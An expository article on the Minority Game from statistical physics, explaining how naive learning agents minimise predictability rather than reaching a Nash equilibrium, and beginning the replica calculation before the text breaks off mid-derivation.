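# Replica solutions of the Minority Game and why its ground state is not a Nash equilibrium

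## The Minority Game and the ideas needed to analyse it

The Minority Game is a mathematical model of competition for something that loses value when too many people want it at once. Many agents repeatedly choose one of two sides without communicating, and those on the less crowded side win the round. Drivers choosing between two roads face roughly this problem, as do traders who would rather buy while most others are selling. Any side that everyone recognises as better fills up, so neither side is good in itself. Each agent learns by keeping score of how well each of a couple of fixed rules of thumb would have done, and favours the one with the better record.

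The game became popular with statistical physicists, who study how large-scale behaviour arises from many interacting parts, because around 2000 a few of them solved it exactly for very large populations. In their solution, the learning agents settle into a state that minimises a well-defined quantity but is not a Nash equilibrium. Individual agents could do better by behaving differently, but they don't notice because of how they keep score.

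### From a bar to a game

The Minority Game descends from a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide independently each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, and past attendance is the only information anyone has. If everyone used the same method to forecast the crowd, everyone would go when the forecast was low and nobody would go when it was high, so the forecast would be wrong either way. People's expectations therefore have to differ.

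Arthur, an economist, wanted a case where deduction from first principles gives no answer. He gave each simulated person a random handful of forecasting rules (the same as last week, the average of the last four weeks, the same as five weeks ago) and had everyone act on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Mean attendance always converged to 60, even though the rules in use never stopped changing. His rough explanation was that a long run of high forecasts would keep people at home and so make the low ones accurate, but he thought it would be hard to make this exact. Exact solutions were not quite his aim, and *The El Farol Bar Problem*, his short history of the puzzle, describes it as a toy problem for illustrating indeterminacy.

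*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplified the puzzle. In each round, an odd number of players choose between two sides, and everyone in the minority gets a point. Players no longer see attendance figures, only which side won in each of the last M rounds. A strategy is a table with one row for each possible record of those M results, and each row gives a side to choose. With M = 3, a table has 8 rows and there are 256 possible tables, and with M = 5 there are more than four billion. Each player draws a few tables at random at the start and keeps them throughout the game. A table earns a virtual point whenever it would have picked the winning side, whether or not the player used it, and the player acts on the table with the most points.

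These changes made the problem much easier for physicists to analyse. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) explains that yes-or-no information shrinks the space of possible strategies, and that a threshold of one half makes the two sides interchangeable. The average attendance is then half the population, so the interest shifts to the fluctuations around it. In the first simulations, with 1001 players, those fluctuations shrank as M went from 6 to 8 to 10. Smaller fluctuations mean more winners per round, so the players wasted less of the available resource, even though they cared only about themselves and saw only which side had won in past rounds.

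### The version that physicists solved

In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina study a slightly altered game. In each round, all N agents see the same information pattern, drawn uniformly at random from P patterns labelled μ = 1, …, P. In the original game the pattern was the record of recent winners, so P = 2^M, but replacing that record with a random signal makes little difference. Each agent i holds two strategies, which are tables with an entry of +1 or −1 for every pattern, and a fair coin decides each entry before play begins. The entry for pattern μ in agent i's table s is $a_{s,i}^{\mu}$, where s = +1 denotes the first table and s = −1 the second.

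Once every agent has acted, add up the actions:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i .$$

The minority is the side opposite to the sign of A, and agent i receives the payoff $-a_i A$, so everyone in the minority gains |A| and everyone in the majority loses |A|. If 101 agents split 51 to 50, then A is 1 or −1 and the group as a whole loses 1. If 100 of them choose the same side, the lone winner gains 99 while each of the others loses 99, for a combined loss of 9801. In general the payoffs add up to −A², so the group always loses, and it loses more when |A| is larger.

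Challet and Zhang had used a fixed one-point reward. The linear payoff is easier to work with, and Marsili, Challet and Zecchina report in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* that the collective behaviour is qualitatively the same. They also address the objection that a sensible agent would pick the best action for each pattern separately instead of choosing between two whole tables. Agents might simplify a hard decision to save effort, though they admit this may not suit traders in a financial market, or an agent might have to commit to a table before learning which pattern has come up. They do not argue strongly for either explanation. Two is the smallest number of tables that leaves an agent anything to learn.

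The learning works as follows. Agent i keeps a score $U_{s,i}$ for each table, starting from zero, and after every round updates both scores:

$$U_{s,i}(t+1) = U_{s,i}(t) - \frac{a_{s,i}^{\mu(t)}\,A(t)}{P} .$$

A table goes up when its entry for the current pattern was on the minority side and down when it was on the majority side. The division by P only sets the scale. In the next round the agent plays table s with probability

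$$\mathrm{Prob}\{s_i(t)=s\} = \frac{e^{\Gamma U_{s,i}(t)}}{e^{\Gamma U_{+,i}(t)}+e^{\Gamma U_{-,i}(t)}} ,$$

which economists know as the logit rule. The number Γ is the learning rate. With Γ close to zero the agent more or less flips a coin between the tables whatever their scores, and as Γ goes to infinity the agent always plays the leader, as in the original game.

A single number sums up what an agent is doing at any time: $m_i$, how often agent i plays the first table minus how often the second. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an agent who uses both equally. From the choice rule, $m_i = \tanh[\Gamma(U_{+,i}-U_{-,i})/2]$. (Challet and colleagues print this without the one half, which amounts to doubling Γ and changes nothing of substance.)

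The score update contains an error because it ignores how an agent's own choice affects A. *The minority game* (Kets, 2007), an economist's review of the physics literature, gives an example. Suppose 51 of 101 agents choose −1 and 50 choose +1, so that A = −1, and that one of the 51 has another table with +1 for the current pattern. This agent loses 1 and credits the other table with a gain of 1. But if the agent had played the other table, 51 agents would have chosen +1, A would have been +1, and the agent would still have lost 1.

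At any value of A, when an agent's two tables disagree, switching from one to the other moves A by 2, so the real payoff of the unplayed table is exactly 2 lower than the payoff the agent credits to it. An agent who keeps score this way is called naive, or a price taker in economics, because it treats A as external even though its own action is one of the terms in the sum. The change in A due to its own action, which it ignores, is its market impact. The error of 2 is small relative to |A|, which is typically dozens or more in a population of thousands.

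### Splitting the tables

An agent's two tables will agree on some patterns and disagree on others, and the agent has a real decision to make only where they disagree. Challet and Marsili, in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, separate the two cases by taking half the sum and half the difference of the tables:

$$\omega_i^{\mu} = \frac{a_{+,i}^{\mu}+a_{-,i}^{\mu}}{2}, \qquad \xi_i^{\mu} = \frac{a_{+,i}^{\mu}-a_{-,i}^{\mu}}{2} .$$

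Here is an agent in a world with only three patterns.

| Pattern μ | First table | Second table | ω | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

On pattern 1 the agent chooses +1 whichever table it uses. On patterns 2 and 3 its action depends on the table. In every row the action equals $\omega_i^{\mu} + s_i\,\xi_i^{\mu}$, where $s_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the table used, and exactly one of ω and ξ is non-zero.

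Adding this up over all agents gives

$$A^{\mu} = \Omega^{\mu} + \sum_{i} \xi_i^{\mu} s_i , \qquad \Omega^{\mu} = \sum_i \omega_i^{\mu} .$$

The first term is the contribution of agents who have no choice on pattern μ because their two strategies prescribe the same action. Two random entries agree half the time, so this covers about half the population, and because the tables never change, $\Omega^{\mu}$ never changes either. Its typical size is $\sqrt{N/2}$, or about 7 for 101 agents, and it can have either sign. Challet and Marsili attribute the whole behaviour of the model to this built-in bias. The other half of the population can cancel the bias through their choice of strategy. If they don't cancel it exactly, the pattern gives some information about which side will win, and the game's predictability measures how much.

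### What simulations showed before there was a theory

The standard measure of how well the agents do as a group is σ², the average of A² over many rounds. Since the payoffs in a round add up to −A², σ² is the agents' average total loss per round, and σ²/N is the average loss per agent.

A natural baseline is a population whose agents ignore their tables and flip coins. Expanding A² gives N squares $a_i^2$, each equal to 1, and cross terms $a_i a_j$, which average to zero when the coins are independent. Random choice therefore gives σ² = N, or σ²/N = 1. The smallest possible value of σ²/N is 1/N, when the group always splits as evenly as possible, and the largest is N, when all agents always make the same choice.

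Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, ran the original game with 11 to 1001 agents and two tables per agent. With 101 agents and a short memory M, the fluctuations were much larger than if the agents had flipped coins, and they varied a lot between runs that differed only in the random tables. As M grew, the fluctuations fell below the coin-flipping level, reached a minimum at M = 6, then rose slowly back towards that level.

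More surprisingly, the values of σ²/N from games with different N and M fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against the ratio 2^M/N. This ratio, the number of patterns per agent, is now written α = P/N and is the game's control parameter, so a game with 100 agents and 50 patterns behaves like one with 1000 agents and 500 patterns. At small α, where many agents share few patterns, σ²/N grows like 1/α as α shrinks. For a fixed number of patterns, the typical imbalance |A| is therefore proportional to N, whereas coin-flippers would produce an imbalance of only about √N. At large α, σ²/N approaches 1 from below. In between, the agents do better than chance without central coordination.

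Two details of that work can confuse a reader who compares it with later papers. Savit and colleagues counted the members of one side instead of using A, which divides the variance by four, so their coin-flipping level is 1/4. They also put the minimum near α = 0.5, because M had to be a whole number and, with 101 agents, M = 5 and M = 6 correspond to α = 0.32 and α = 0.63. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues merged some pairs of rows in the tables (rows whose records differ only in the oldest outcome), which allows any number of rows, and found the minimum at about 0.35. Moro, in *The Minority Game*, a widely used introductory guide, still quotes 1/2.

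Manuca and colleagues also ran the game with one table per agent, which serves as a control because the agents cannot learn. In these runs, σ scattered around the coin-flipping value for every M, so the dip comes from agents choosing between tables, not from the tables themselves.

Challet and Marsili then compared games with 32, 64 and 128 patterns and placed the minimum at α ≈ 0.34. The comparison suggested that in a very large game the minimum is a sharp kink. They also found that the predictability falls to zero at the same point. This looks like a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system as a parameter crosses a critical value, such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a particular temperature. The analytical value of the critical point is 0.3374, and deriving it takes a few ideas from game theory and the physics of magnets.

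### Equilibrium, energy and quenched disorder

The Minority Game literature calls an agent's tables strategies, but game theorists use the word more broadly. (Kets avoids the clash by calling the tables "response modes".) In game theory, a pure strategy is a definite choice, and a mixed strategy is a set of probabilities for choosing at random among the pure ones. Here an agent's pure strategies are always playing the first table ($m_i = 1$) and always playing the second ($m_i = -1$). Any value of $m_i$ in between is a mixed strategy.

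A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent can gain by changing behaviour while all the others keep theirs. Kets describes the equilibria of a single round with no tables, in which each of an odd number of agents picks a side. If nobody randomises, the equilibria are exactly the splits that are as even as possible, such as 51 to 50. An agent on the side of 50 would lose by moving, and an agent on the side of 51 would gain nothing, because its new side would become the majority. For 101 agents there are about 4 × 10²⁹ such splits. There is also an equilibrium in which everybody flips a fair coin. If all the others do so, an agent loses 1 on average whichever side it picks, so no change of behaviour helps. The total loss per round is N with coin-flipping but only 1 with a near-even split, so a Nash equilibrium is not necessarily efficient.

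The definition of a Nash equilibrium stays the same when agents use tables, but each agent has fewer options. It can only change how often it plays each table, not choose a side separately for each pattern. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when no agent could reduce its average loss over all the patterns by changing its own $m_i$.

The physicist's counterpart to an equilibrium starts from an energy function, which assigns a number to every configuration of a system in such a way that the system's own motion lowers it, as a ball with friction rolls downhill. The configuration with the lowest value is the ground state. In the simplest models of a magnet, each atom is a "spin" that points up or down, $s_i = +1$ or $s_i = -1$, and the energy is a sum of terms for single spins and for pairs. The Minority Game has the same form. Square the expression for $A^{\mu}$, average over patterns (the bar),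 and the group's loss becomes

$$\overline{A^2} = \overline{\Omega^2} + 2\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j , \qquad h_i = \overline{\Omega\,\xi_i}, \quad J_{ij} = \overline{\xi_i \xi_j} .$$

An agent's choice of table acts like a spin, $h_i$ acts like a magnetic field on that spin, and $J_{ij}$ couples two agents. The group loses less if the two agents make opposite choices when $J_{ij}$ is positive, or the same choice when it is negative.

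Learning agents don't necessarily lower this loss, or any other function. De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, point out that selfish agents each pursue their own payoff, so a system of them generally has no energy function. The single-round game is an exception because it is what economists call a potential game, in which one function tracks every agent's incentive to switch sides. With the linear payoff that function is A²/2, which falls by exactly what a lone agent gains by switching. But this holds for agents who judge a switch by its real effect. Naive agents misjudge that effect, and it isn't obvious which function, if any, their learning lowers.

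The last idea is quenched disorder, which means random features that are fixed at the start while everything else changes. The standard example is a spin glass, an alloy with magnetic impurities frozen at random positions, and Savit and colleagues had already noticed that the Minority Game resembles one. The game's quenched disorder is the strategy tables, which fix every $\Omega^{\mu}$, $h_i$ and $J_{ij}$, while the scores and choices change from round to round.

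Working out the behaviour for every possible deal of the tables is impossible, but in a very large system some overall quantities are the same for practically every deal, so it is enough to compute their average over all deals. The replica method, which physicists developed for spin glasses, is a way of computing such averages.

After the strategy tables are dealt and naive agents have played for a very long time, each agent settles at some value of $m_i$. The first problem is to find these values and the loss σ² they imply at each α. The second is to determine whether an agent that could see the true effect of its own choices would want to change its $m_i$ while all the others carried on as before.

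## How the agents' learning minimises predictability

To find where each $m_i$ settles, suppose first that every agent holds it fixed. On a given pattern μ, A still varies from one round to the next, because any agent with $m_i$ strictly between −1 and 1 picks its table at random. But it varies around a definite average,

$$\langle A^{\mu}\rangle = \Omega^{\mu} + \sum_i \xi_i^{\mu}\, m_i ,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over those random choices. If this average is +6 on some pattern, side −1 usually wins when the pattern comes up. The predictability of the game is the average over patterns of the square,

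$$H = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \langle A^{\mu}\rangle^2 ,$$

and the squaring keeps a +6 on one pattern from cancelling a −6 on another.

Marsili and colleagues interpret H as information that an outsider could exploit. A newcomer who always chose −1 on the pattern above would gain 5 per round on average, which is the 6 minus the 1 by which the newcomer's own action changes A. If H = 0, no pattern favours either side, so the newcomer has nothing to exploit.

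### Predictable loss and random loss

H is not the same thing as the group's loss, because σ² also counts the random scatter of A around its average. Agent i's action is $\omega_i^{\mu} + s_i\xi_i^{\mu}$, and only $s_i$ is random. Since $s_i^2$ always equals 1 and the average of $s_i$ is $m_i$, the variance of $s_i$ is $1 - m_i^2$. If the agents choose independently of one another, their variances add up, and averaging over patterns gives

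$$\sigma^2 = H + \sum_i \overline{\xi_i^2}\,(1-m_i^2) .$$

The loss has a predictable part, H, and a random part, which comes from agents switching at random between their tables. An agent who always plays the same table adds nothing to the random part. An agent's two tables disagree on about half the patterns, so $\overline{\xi_i^2}$ is close to 1/2 and the random part is close to N(1 − Q)/2, where Q is the average of $m_i^2$.

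At the start of the game all scores are zero, so every $m_i$ is zero. H is then the average of $\Omega^2$, about N/2, and the random part is also about N/2. The total loss is N, the same as if every agent chose by flipping a coin. From there the loss can fall because H falls or because agents favour one of their strategies more consistently.

One part can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a game has one pattern and two agents, each holding one table that prescribes +1 and another that prescribes −1. Here $H = (m_1+m_2)^2$. If both agents flip coins to choose their tables, H is 0 and the average loss is 2. If one always plays +1 and the other always plays −1, H is still 0, but the average loss is also 0.

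### From scores to gradient descent

In a single round a table's score changes by |A|/P, which is about 0.06 with 1000 agents, 500 patterns and an imbalance of about 30. The direction of the change depends on which pattern came up, so only the table's average performance over all P patterns produces a steady trend. Sampling all the patterns takes on the order of P rounds, so Challet and colleagues measure time in units of P rounds, writing τ = t/P.

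Consider a short stretch dτ of this slower time. In a very large game it still contains a huge number of rounds, P dτ of them. The scores barely move during the stretch, so the choice probabilities barely move either, while nature draws a new pattern and the agents draw new choices in every round. Challet and colleagues invoke the law of large numbers here and replace the accumulated score changes by their average. (Other physicists disputed this step, for reasons that come up below.)

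The rest is short. Subtracting one score update from the other shows that $U_{+,i}-U_{-,i}$ changes by $-2\xi_i^{\mu}A/P$ in a round. One unit of τ contains P rounds, so

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\left(U_{+,i}-U_{-,i}\right) = -2\,\overline{\xi_i\langle A\rangle} .$$

Patterns on which the agent's tables agree drop out, because $\xi_i$ is zero there. Since $m_i = \tanh[\Gamma(U_{+,i}-U_{-,i})/2]$ and the derivative of tanh x is 1 − tanh² x,

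$$\frac{dm_i}{d\tau} = -\Gamma\,(1-m_i^2)\,\overline{\xi_i\langle A\rangle} .$$

Now differentiate H. Each $\langle A^{\mu}\rangle$ contains $m_i$ multiplied by $\xi_i^{\mu}$, so $\partial H/\partial m_i = 2\,\overline{\xi_i\langle A\rangle}$, which is the same average again. Therefore

$$\frac{dm_i}{d\tau} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Gamma\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial m_i}\,(1-m_i^2) .$$

Challet and colleagues have Γ where this equation has Γ/2 because their formula for $m_i$ is missing a factor of one half. *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs* (2026), which extends the model to agents who compete within groups, also has Γ/2.

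This is gradient descent, which means that every $m_i$ moves in the direction that lowers H, and moves faster where the slope is steeper. The factor $1-m_i^2$ slows the motion near the limits of −1 and 1. Adding up the contributions of all agents gives the rate at which H itself changes:

$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = -\frac{\Gamma}{2}\sum_i (1-m_i^2)\left(\frac{\partial H}{\partial m_i}\right)^2 \le 0 .$$

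So H is an energy function for the learning agents (technically, a Lyapunov function). We can therefore find where the agents end up by minimising H, without following their whole history of play.

Agents lower H without calculating it or trying to, because an agent that exploits a bias in A also reduces that bias. Suppose the agent from the earlier three-pattern example, with ξ = 0, −1 and +1, starts at $m_i = 0$, and the average of A is +6 on pattern 2 and −3 on pattern 3. The first table prescribes −1 on pattern 2 and +1 on pattern 3, the minority side both times, so that table's score rises and the agent plays it more often. If $m_i$ goes all the way to 1, the average moves from 6 to 5 on pattern 2 and from −3 to −2 on pattern 3, and the sum of the two squares falls from 45 to 29.

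The result depends on the agents' being naive. If they allowed for their own effect on A, they would lower σ² instead of H.

### A magnet made of agents

Multiplying out the squares in H gives

$$H = \overline{\Omega^2} + 2\sum_i h_i m_i + \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\, m_i m_j ,$$

with the same fields $h_i$ and couplings $J_{ij}$ (the overlap of $\xi_i$ and $\xi_j$) as in the formula for the group's loss. The formulas differ in the terms with i = j. An individual choice $s_i$ always squares to 1, whereas $m_i^2$ can be anything from 0 to 1. That difference is the random part of the loss.

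The self-coupling $J_{ii}$ is about 1/2 for every agent. Each agent is also coupled to the N − 1 others, with couplings that are random in sign and typically about 1/(2√P) in size, or 0.02 for P = 500 patterns. The fields are random too, with a variance that Challet and Marsili put at 1/(4α). The game therefore behaves like a magnet in which every spin interacts weakly with every other, in a field that differs from spin to spin.

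Challet and Marsili also noticed that the couplings have the form used in models of memory. The best known of these is the Hopfield model of 1982. It consists of N neurons, each either firing (+1) or silent (−1), and it stores P patterns of activity. Hebb's rule sets the coupling between two neurons by multiplying their entries in each stored pattern and adding up the products. The energy, as written in *Hierarchical neural networks perform both serial and parallel processing* (2014), is

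$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\sum_{\mu}\xi_i^{\mu}\xi_j^{\mu}\Big) S_i S_j .$$

Because of the minus sign, the energy is low when the network resembles a stored pattern. According to *Analysis of Hopfield Model as Associative Memory* (2024), this construction is meant to put local minima at the patterns, so that a network started near one settles into it and recalls it.

In the Minority Game the $\xi_i^{\mu}$ take the place of the memories and the sign is reversed, so resembling a pattern raises the energy. (The entries are also zero half the time, and the normalisation is by P rather than N.) Resembling pattern μ means that the agents who have a choice on that pattern crowd onto one side. At the lowest energy, they lean only far enough to cancel the fixed bias $\Omega^{\mu}$, which is of order √N, whereas recalling a memory would take a lean of order N.

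Rewarding the majority instead of the minority gives the energy the same sign as in the Hopfield model. In *Statistical mechanics of the majority game* (2003), the agents settle in local minima of a Hopfield-like energy, and their herding is mathematically the same as recalling a memory.

Brunel and Zecchina (1994) had already studied an even more closely related problem in *Response Functions Improving Performance in Analog Attractor Neural Networks*. They considered a network that is recalling one memory while the other P − 1 interfere with it. They let each neuron's activity take any value from 0 to 1 and looked for the activities that minimise the sum of squared overlaps with the unwanted memories. Like the predictability, this is a sum of squares of linear functions of the unknowns. Zecchina later solved the Minority Game with two other physicists, and the calculation carried over with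 few changes.

In the neural network, silencing every neuron would remove the interference, but the network would recall nothing, so Brunel and Zecchina had to fix the average activity in advance. In the game, the bias Ω prevents the corresponding state, with every $m_i$ equal to zero, from being the minimum. If each agent's tables are exact opposites, Ω vanishes on every pattern and H is zero before any agent has learned anything, so learning cannot reduce it. Challet and Marsili simulated this case and found that σ² was never below N at any α.

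### One valley

Random couplings usually make an energy function very hard to minimise. A spin glass's energy has a huge number of separate valleys, and the one the system ends up in depends on where it started. H is much simpler because it is a sum of squares.

Every $\langle A^{\mu}\rangle$ changes linearly along the straight line between any two configurations of the $m_i$, so its square is either constant or an upward-opening parabola. H is an average of these squares, so it never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends. If a local minimum were not global, H would decrease immediately along the line from it to a global minimum, so it would not be a local minimum. Every local minimum is therefore global. If there are several, H takes its minimum value everywhere on the line between any two of them, so they form one connected region.

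The argument holds only if the $m_i$ can vary continuously. Suppose each agent in the two-agent game above, where $H = (m_1+m_2)^2$, must commit to a single table. The states (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have H = 0, but changing one agent at a time means passing through a state with H = 4, so there are two separate minima. With continuous values, the pair can move from one state to the other along $m_1 = -m_2$ while H stays at zero. Brunel and Zecchina found the same difference. Their graded neurons had a single connected set of minima, while a version restricted to the values −1, 0 and 1 required replica symmetry breaking, which signals many distinct states.

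Predictability is lowest at a single point when α is above its critical value, but across a region extending in many directions when α is below it. This will matter for σ².

### The objection that the noise doesn't go away

The equation for $m_i$ has no noise in it, even though the agents make random choices in every round. Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues at Oxford thought this was wrong. *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market* (1999) had introduced their version of the game, with continuous bids and a "temperature" T, which is 1/Γ in the notation used here. Their equations kept two sources of randomness, the information pattern and each agent's random choice of strategy.

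Challet, Marsili and Zecchina objected in *Comment on: Thermal model for Adaptive Competition in a Market* (2000) that the Oxford group had not rescaled time. They argued that when time is measured in units of the number of patterns, both kinds of randomness average out and T only sets how fast the system evolves. They made an exception for low temperatures in the crowded phase (α below the critical value), where their own equation becomes unstable.

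*Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"* (2000) accepted averaging over the information but not over the agents' choices. Cavagna and colleagues wrote that replacing a random choice by its average lets an agent play a blend of its strategies, when the rules allow only one at a time, and loses fluctuations that are correlated across agents. They agreed that some of their high-temperature results came from simulations that were too short, and that minimising H gave the right answer above the critical point. Below it, they said, the method failed completely, so it should not be called an exact solution.

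Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington (2000), in *Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game*, then worked out how large the noise is. The random kicks to different agents' scores have covariances of only order 1/N, but all N agents respond to the same A, so the kicks are correlated and their combined effect does not shrink as the population grows. Garrahan and colleagues also rejected Challet and colleagues' explanation that a neglected inertial term in the equation of motion caused the mismatch below the critical point. At zero temperature, first-order equations without this term matched the simulations at every α.

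### What survives the noise

Marsili and Challet (2001), in *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*, conceded that the noise does not vanish in a large game. During a stretch dτ, a score receives P dτ random kicks of typical size σ/P, whose variances add up to (σ²/P) dτ. This does not shrink as N grows, because σ² and P both grow in proportion to N. The earlier argument was right that the random terms are mostly independent from round to round, but it didn't allow for their size, which grows like √N.

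H, calculated from the agents' choice probabilities at each instant, does not fall steadily. The probabilities fluctuate around their long-run averages by an amount of order √Γ, and H is certain to keep decreasing only in the limit Γ → 0.

What rescues the solution is a statement about the long-run averages. Let $f_{s,i}$ be the frequency with which agent i plays table s once the game has reached a steady state. The noise averages to zero over a long time, so the score of table s drifts at the average rate

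$$v_{s,i} = -\overline{a_{s,i}\langle A\rangle} ,$$

where $\langle A^{\mu}\rangle$ depends only on the frequencies. If an agent goes on using two tables, their scores must drift at the same rate, since otherwise the gap between them would grow without limit and the agent would abandon the one that fell behind. A table that the agent has abandoned must drift at a lower rate, or at most the same one.

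Marsili and Challet then showed that the conditions for the learning's steady state are identical to the standard conditions for minimising H over all frequencies that are non-negative and add up to one for each agent. Because H is convex, any set of frequencies that satisfies them minimises H. This holds at any finite learning rate, with all the noise included, because the payoff is linear in A, so an agent's average score depends on the others only through how often they play each table.

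With two tables the conditions take a simple form. Half the difference between the two drift rates is

$$v_i = -h_i - \sum_j J_{ij}\, m_j = -\frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial H}{\partial m_i} .$$

If $v_i$ is not zero, the gap between the scores widens indefinitely and the agent becomes frozen, always playing the same table, with $m_i$ equal to the sign of $v_i$. H would fall further if a frozen agent's $m_i$ could go beyond its limits of 1 and −1. If $v_i$ is zero, the gap stays bounded and the agent is fickle, meaning it keeps switching between the tables.

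Whether an agent freezes or stays fickle depends on how its own term compares with everybody else's, as Challet and Marsili had already described. The drift is $v_i = -\tilde h_i - J_{ii}m_i$, where $\tilde h_i$ is $h_i$ plus the sum over the other agents, and the self-coupling $J_{ii}$ is about 1/2. If $\tilde h_i = -0.2$, the drift vanishes at $m_i = 0.4$, so the agent is fickle and plays its first table 70% of the time. If $\tilde h_i = -0.7$, no allowed value of $m_i$ makes the drift vanish, so the agent freezes on its first table and the gap between the scores grows by 0.4 every P rounds. An agent freezes when $|\tilde h_i|$ is larger than about 1/2.

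An agent therefore freezes only if one table is so much better than the other that it stays ahead even while the agent is using it. A fickle agent's tables are closer in quality, and whichever one the agent is not using looks better.

When α is large, the other agents' $m_j$ are close to zero, so $\tilde h_i$ is nearly the fixed field $h_i$, whose standard deviation is 1/(2√α). At α = 9 this is 1/6, so a field of size 1/2 is three standard deviations from zero, which about 3 agents in 1000 reach. Challet and Marsili estimated from this that the frozen fraction shrinks roughly like $e^{-\alpha/2}$. Their simulations gave a slower exponential decline, with 0.37 in place of 1/2 in the exponent.

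The noise does leave a mark on the group's loss. The identity for σ² assumed that agents' choices are independent, and if the probabilities jitter together, they are not. Marsili and Challet's corrected version adds one more term to the right-hand side of that identity,

$$\sum_{i\neq j} J_{ij}\,\langle\delta_i\,\delta_j\rangle , \qquad \delta_i = \tanh y_i - m_i ,$$

where $\tanh y_i$ is the instantaneous value that fluctuates around the long-run average $m_i$. They showed that above the critical α the fluctuations of different agents are independent in a large game, so the extra term vanishes and σ² follows from the minimum of H alone. Below it the term survives, and σ² depends on the learning rate. Cavagna and colleagues were therefore right that averaging over choices loses correlated fluctuations, but the loss affects σ² only in the crowded phase.

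Marsili and Challet's treatment of the fluctuations was not fully rigorous. They assumed that the noise has the same strength for every pattern, which agreed with their simulations but couldn't be proved in general. In *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games*, Coolen (2002) added that the noise can't be assumed in advance to be Gaussian, since small deviations in N agents' scores might add up. Coolen and Heimel (2001) had already solved the dynamics separately using generating functionals, a method that follows the whole course of the game without assuming that anything is minimised. In *Dynamical Solution of the On-Line Minority Game*, they credit the earlier approach with finding the correct critical point and correctly describing some of the behaviour above it.

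## The replica calculation step by step

Naive agents end up, on average, at the minimum of H. Solving the game therefore means finding the lowest value of

$$H = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\Big(\Omega^{\mu}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i^{\mu}m_i\Big)^2$$

when every $m_i$ lies between −1 and 1. For one particular deal of the tables a computer can search for this minimum directly, and Challet and colleagues did so for games with 64 patterns. A theory has to cover practically every large deal at once. The replica method does this by rewriting the minimum as an integral and then averaging over the tables before evaluating that integral. The calculation below is for agents with two tables who ignore their own impact (η = 0). Marsili and colleagues carry it out for any number of tables.

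### A minimum as an integral

Give every configuration of the $m_i$ the weight $e^{-\beta H}$, where β is a positive number, and add up the weights:

$$Z(\beta) = \int_{-1}^{1}dm_1\cdots\int_{-1}^{1}dm_N\; e^{-\beta H} .$$

In physics Z is the partition function and 1/β is the temperature. When β is zero, all configurations count equally. As β grows, those with a low H count for more and more, and in the limit only the lowest matter:

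$$\min H = -\lim_{\beta\to\infty}\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(\beta) .$$

For a single variable m with H = 3 + m², the minimum is 3. With Z = ∫ dm e^(−βH), the value of −(1/β) ln Z is 3.017 at β = 100 and 3.003 at β = 1000. The excess over 3 comes from the width of the region around the minimum that contributes to the integral, and it disappears as the temperature goes to zero.

This temperature is a device for finding the minimum and is unrelated to how the agents choose. Challet and colleagues warn against confusing β with the learning rate Γ. The two are easy to confuse because, as De Martino and Marsili point out in their review, Γ resembles a temperature in two contradictory ways. A larger Γ makes each agent's choices less random, as cooling would, but makes the motion of the whole population noisier, as heating would.

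The artificial temperature acquires a meaning if agents forget. According to Challet and colleagues, if each score loses a small fraction ε of its value in every round, the steady state corresponds to H at a finite temperature, with β proportional to Γ/ε. Agents with perfect memory have ε = 0, so their temperature is zero.

### Why the logarithm needs averaging, and how replicas do it

Z depends on the tables through every $\Omega^{\mu}$ and $\xi_i^{\mu}$. The minimum of H per agent is nearly the same for almost all large deals, so we only need its average over deals, which requires the average of ln Z.

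Averaging Z would be much easier, but it gives the wrong answer. Suppose that in games with 100 agents, 99% of deals have a minimum of 0.3 per agent and 1% have a minimum of 0.1. At β = 1, Z is then roughly $e^{-30}$ for the common deals and $e^{-10}$ for the rare ones. The rare deals contribute about five million times as much to the average of Z as the common deals combined. Averaging Z and then taking the logarithm gives 0.146 per agent, a value that no deal has. Taking the logarithm before averaging gives 0.298, which is close to the typical 0.3.

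The trouble is that the average of a logarithm is hard to compute, while the average of a power is often easy. The replica method connects the two through

$$\ln Z = \lim_{n\to 0}\frac{Z^n-1}{n} .$$

This follows from $Z^n = e^{n\ln Z}$, which is close to 1 + n ln Z when n is small. For Z = 10 and n = 0.01 the fraction is 2.329, and the logarithm of 10 is 2.303. Averaging both sides over the tables gives

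$$\mathbb{E}[\ln Z] = \lim_{n\to 0}\frac{1}{n}\ln \mathbb{E}[Z^n] ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all deals.

When n is a whole number, $Z^n$ is a product of n identical integrals. It describes n copies of the same game, called replicas. They all have the same tables, but the configuration $m_1^a,\dots,m_N^a$ of each replica a varies independently of the others. The plan is to compute $\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$ for n = 1, 2, 3, …, find a formula in which n need not be a whole number, and then let n go to zero.

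### Averaging over the tables

The weight of the n replicas contains, for each pattern μ, the factor

$$\prod_{a=1}^{n} e^{-\beta (A_a^{\mu})^2/P}, \qquad A_a^{\mu} = \sum_{i}\left[\frac{1+m_i^a}{2}\,a_{+,i}^{\mu}+\frac{1-m_i^a}{2}\,a_{-,i}^{\mu}\right].$$

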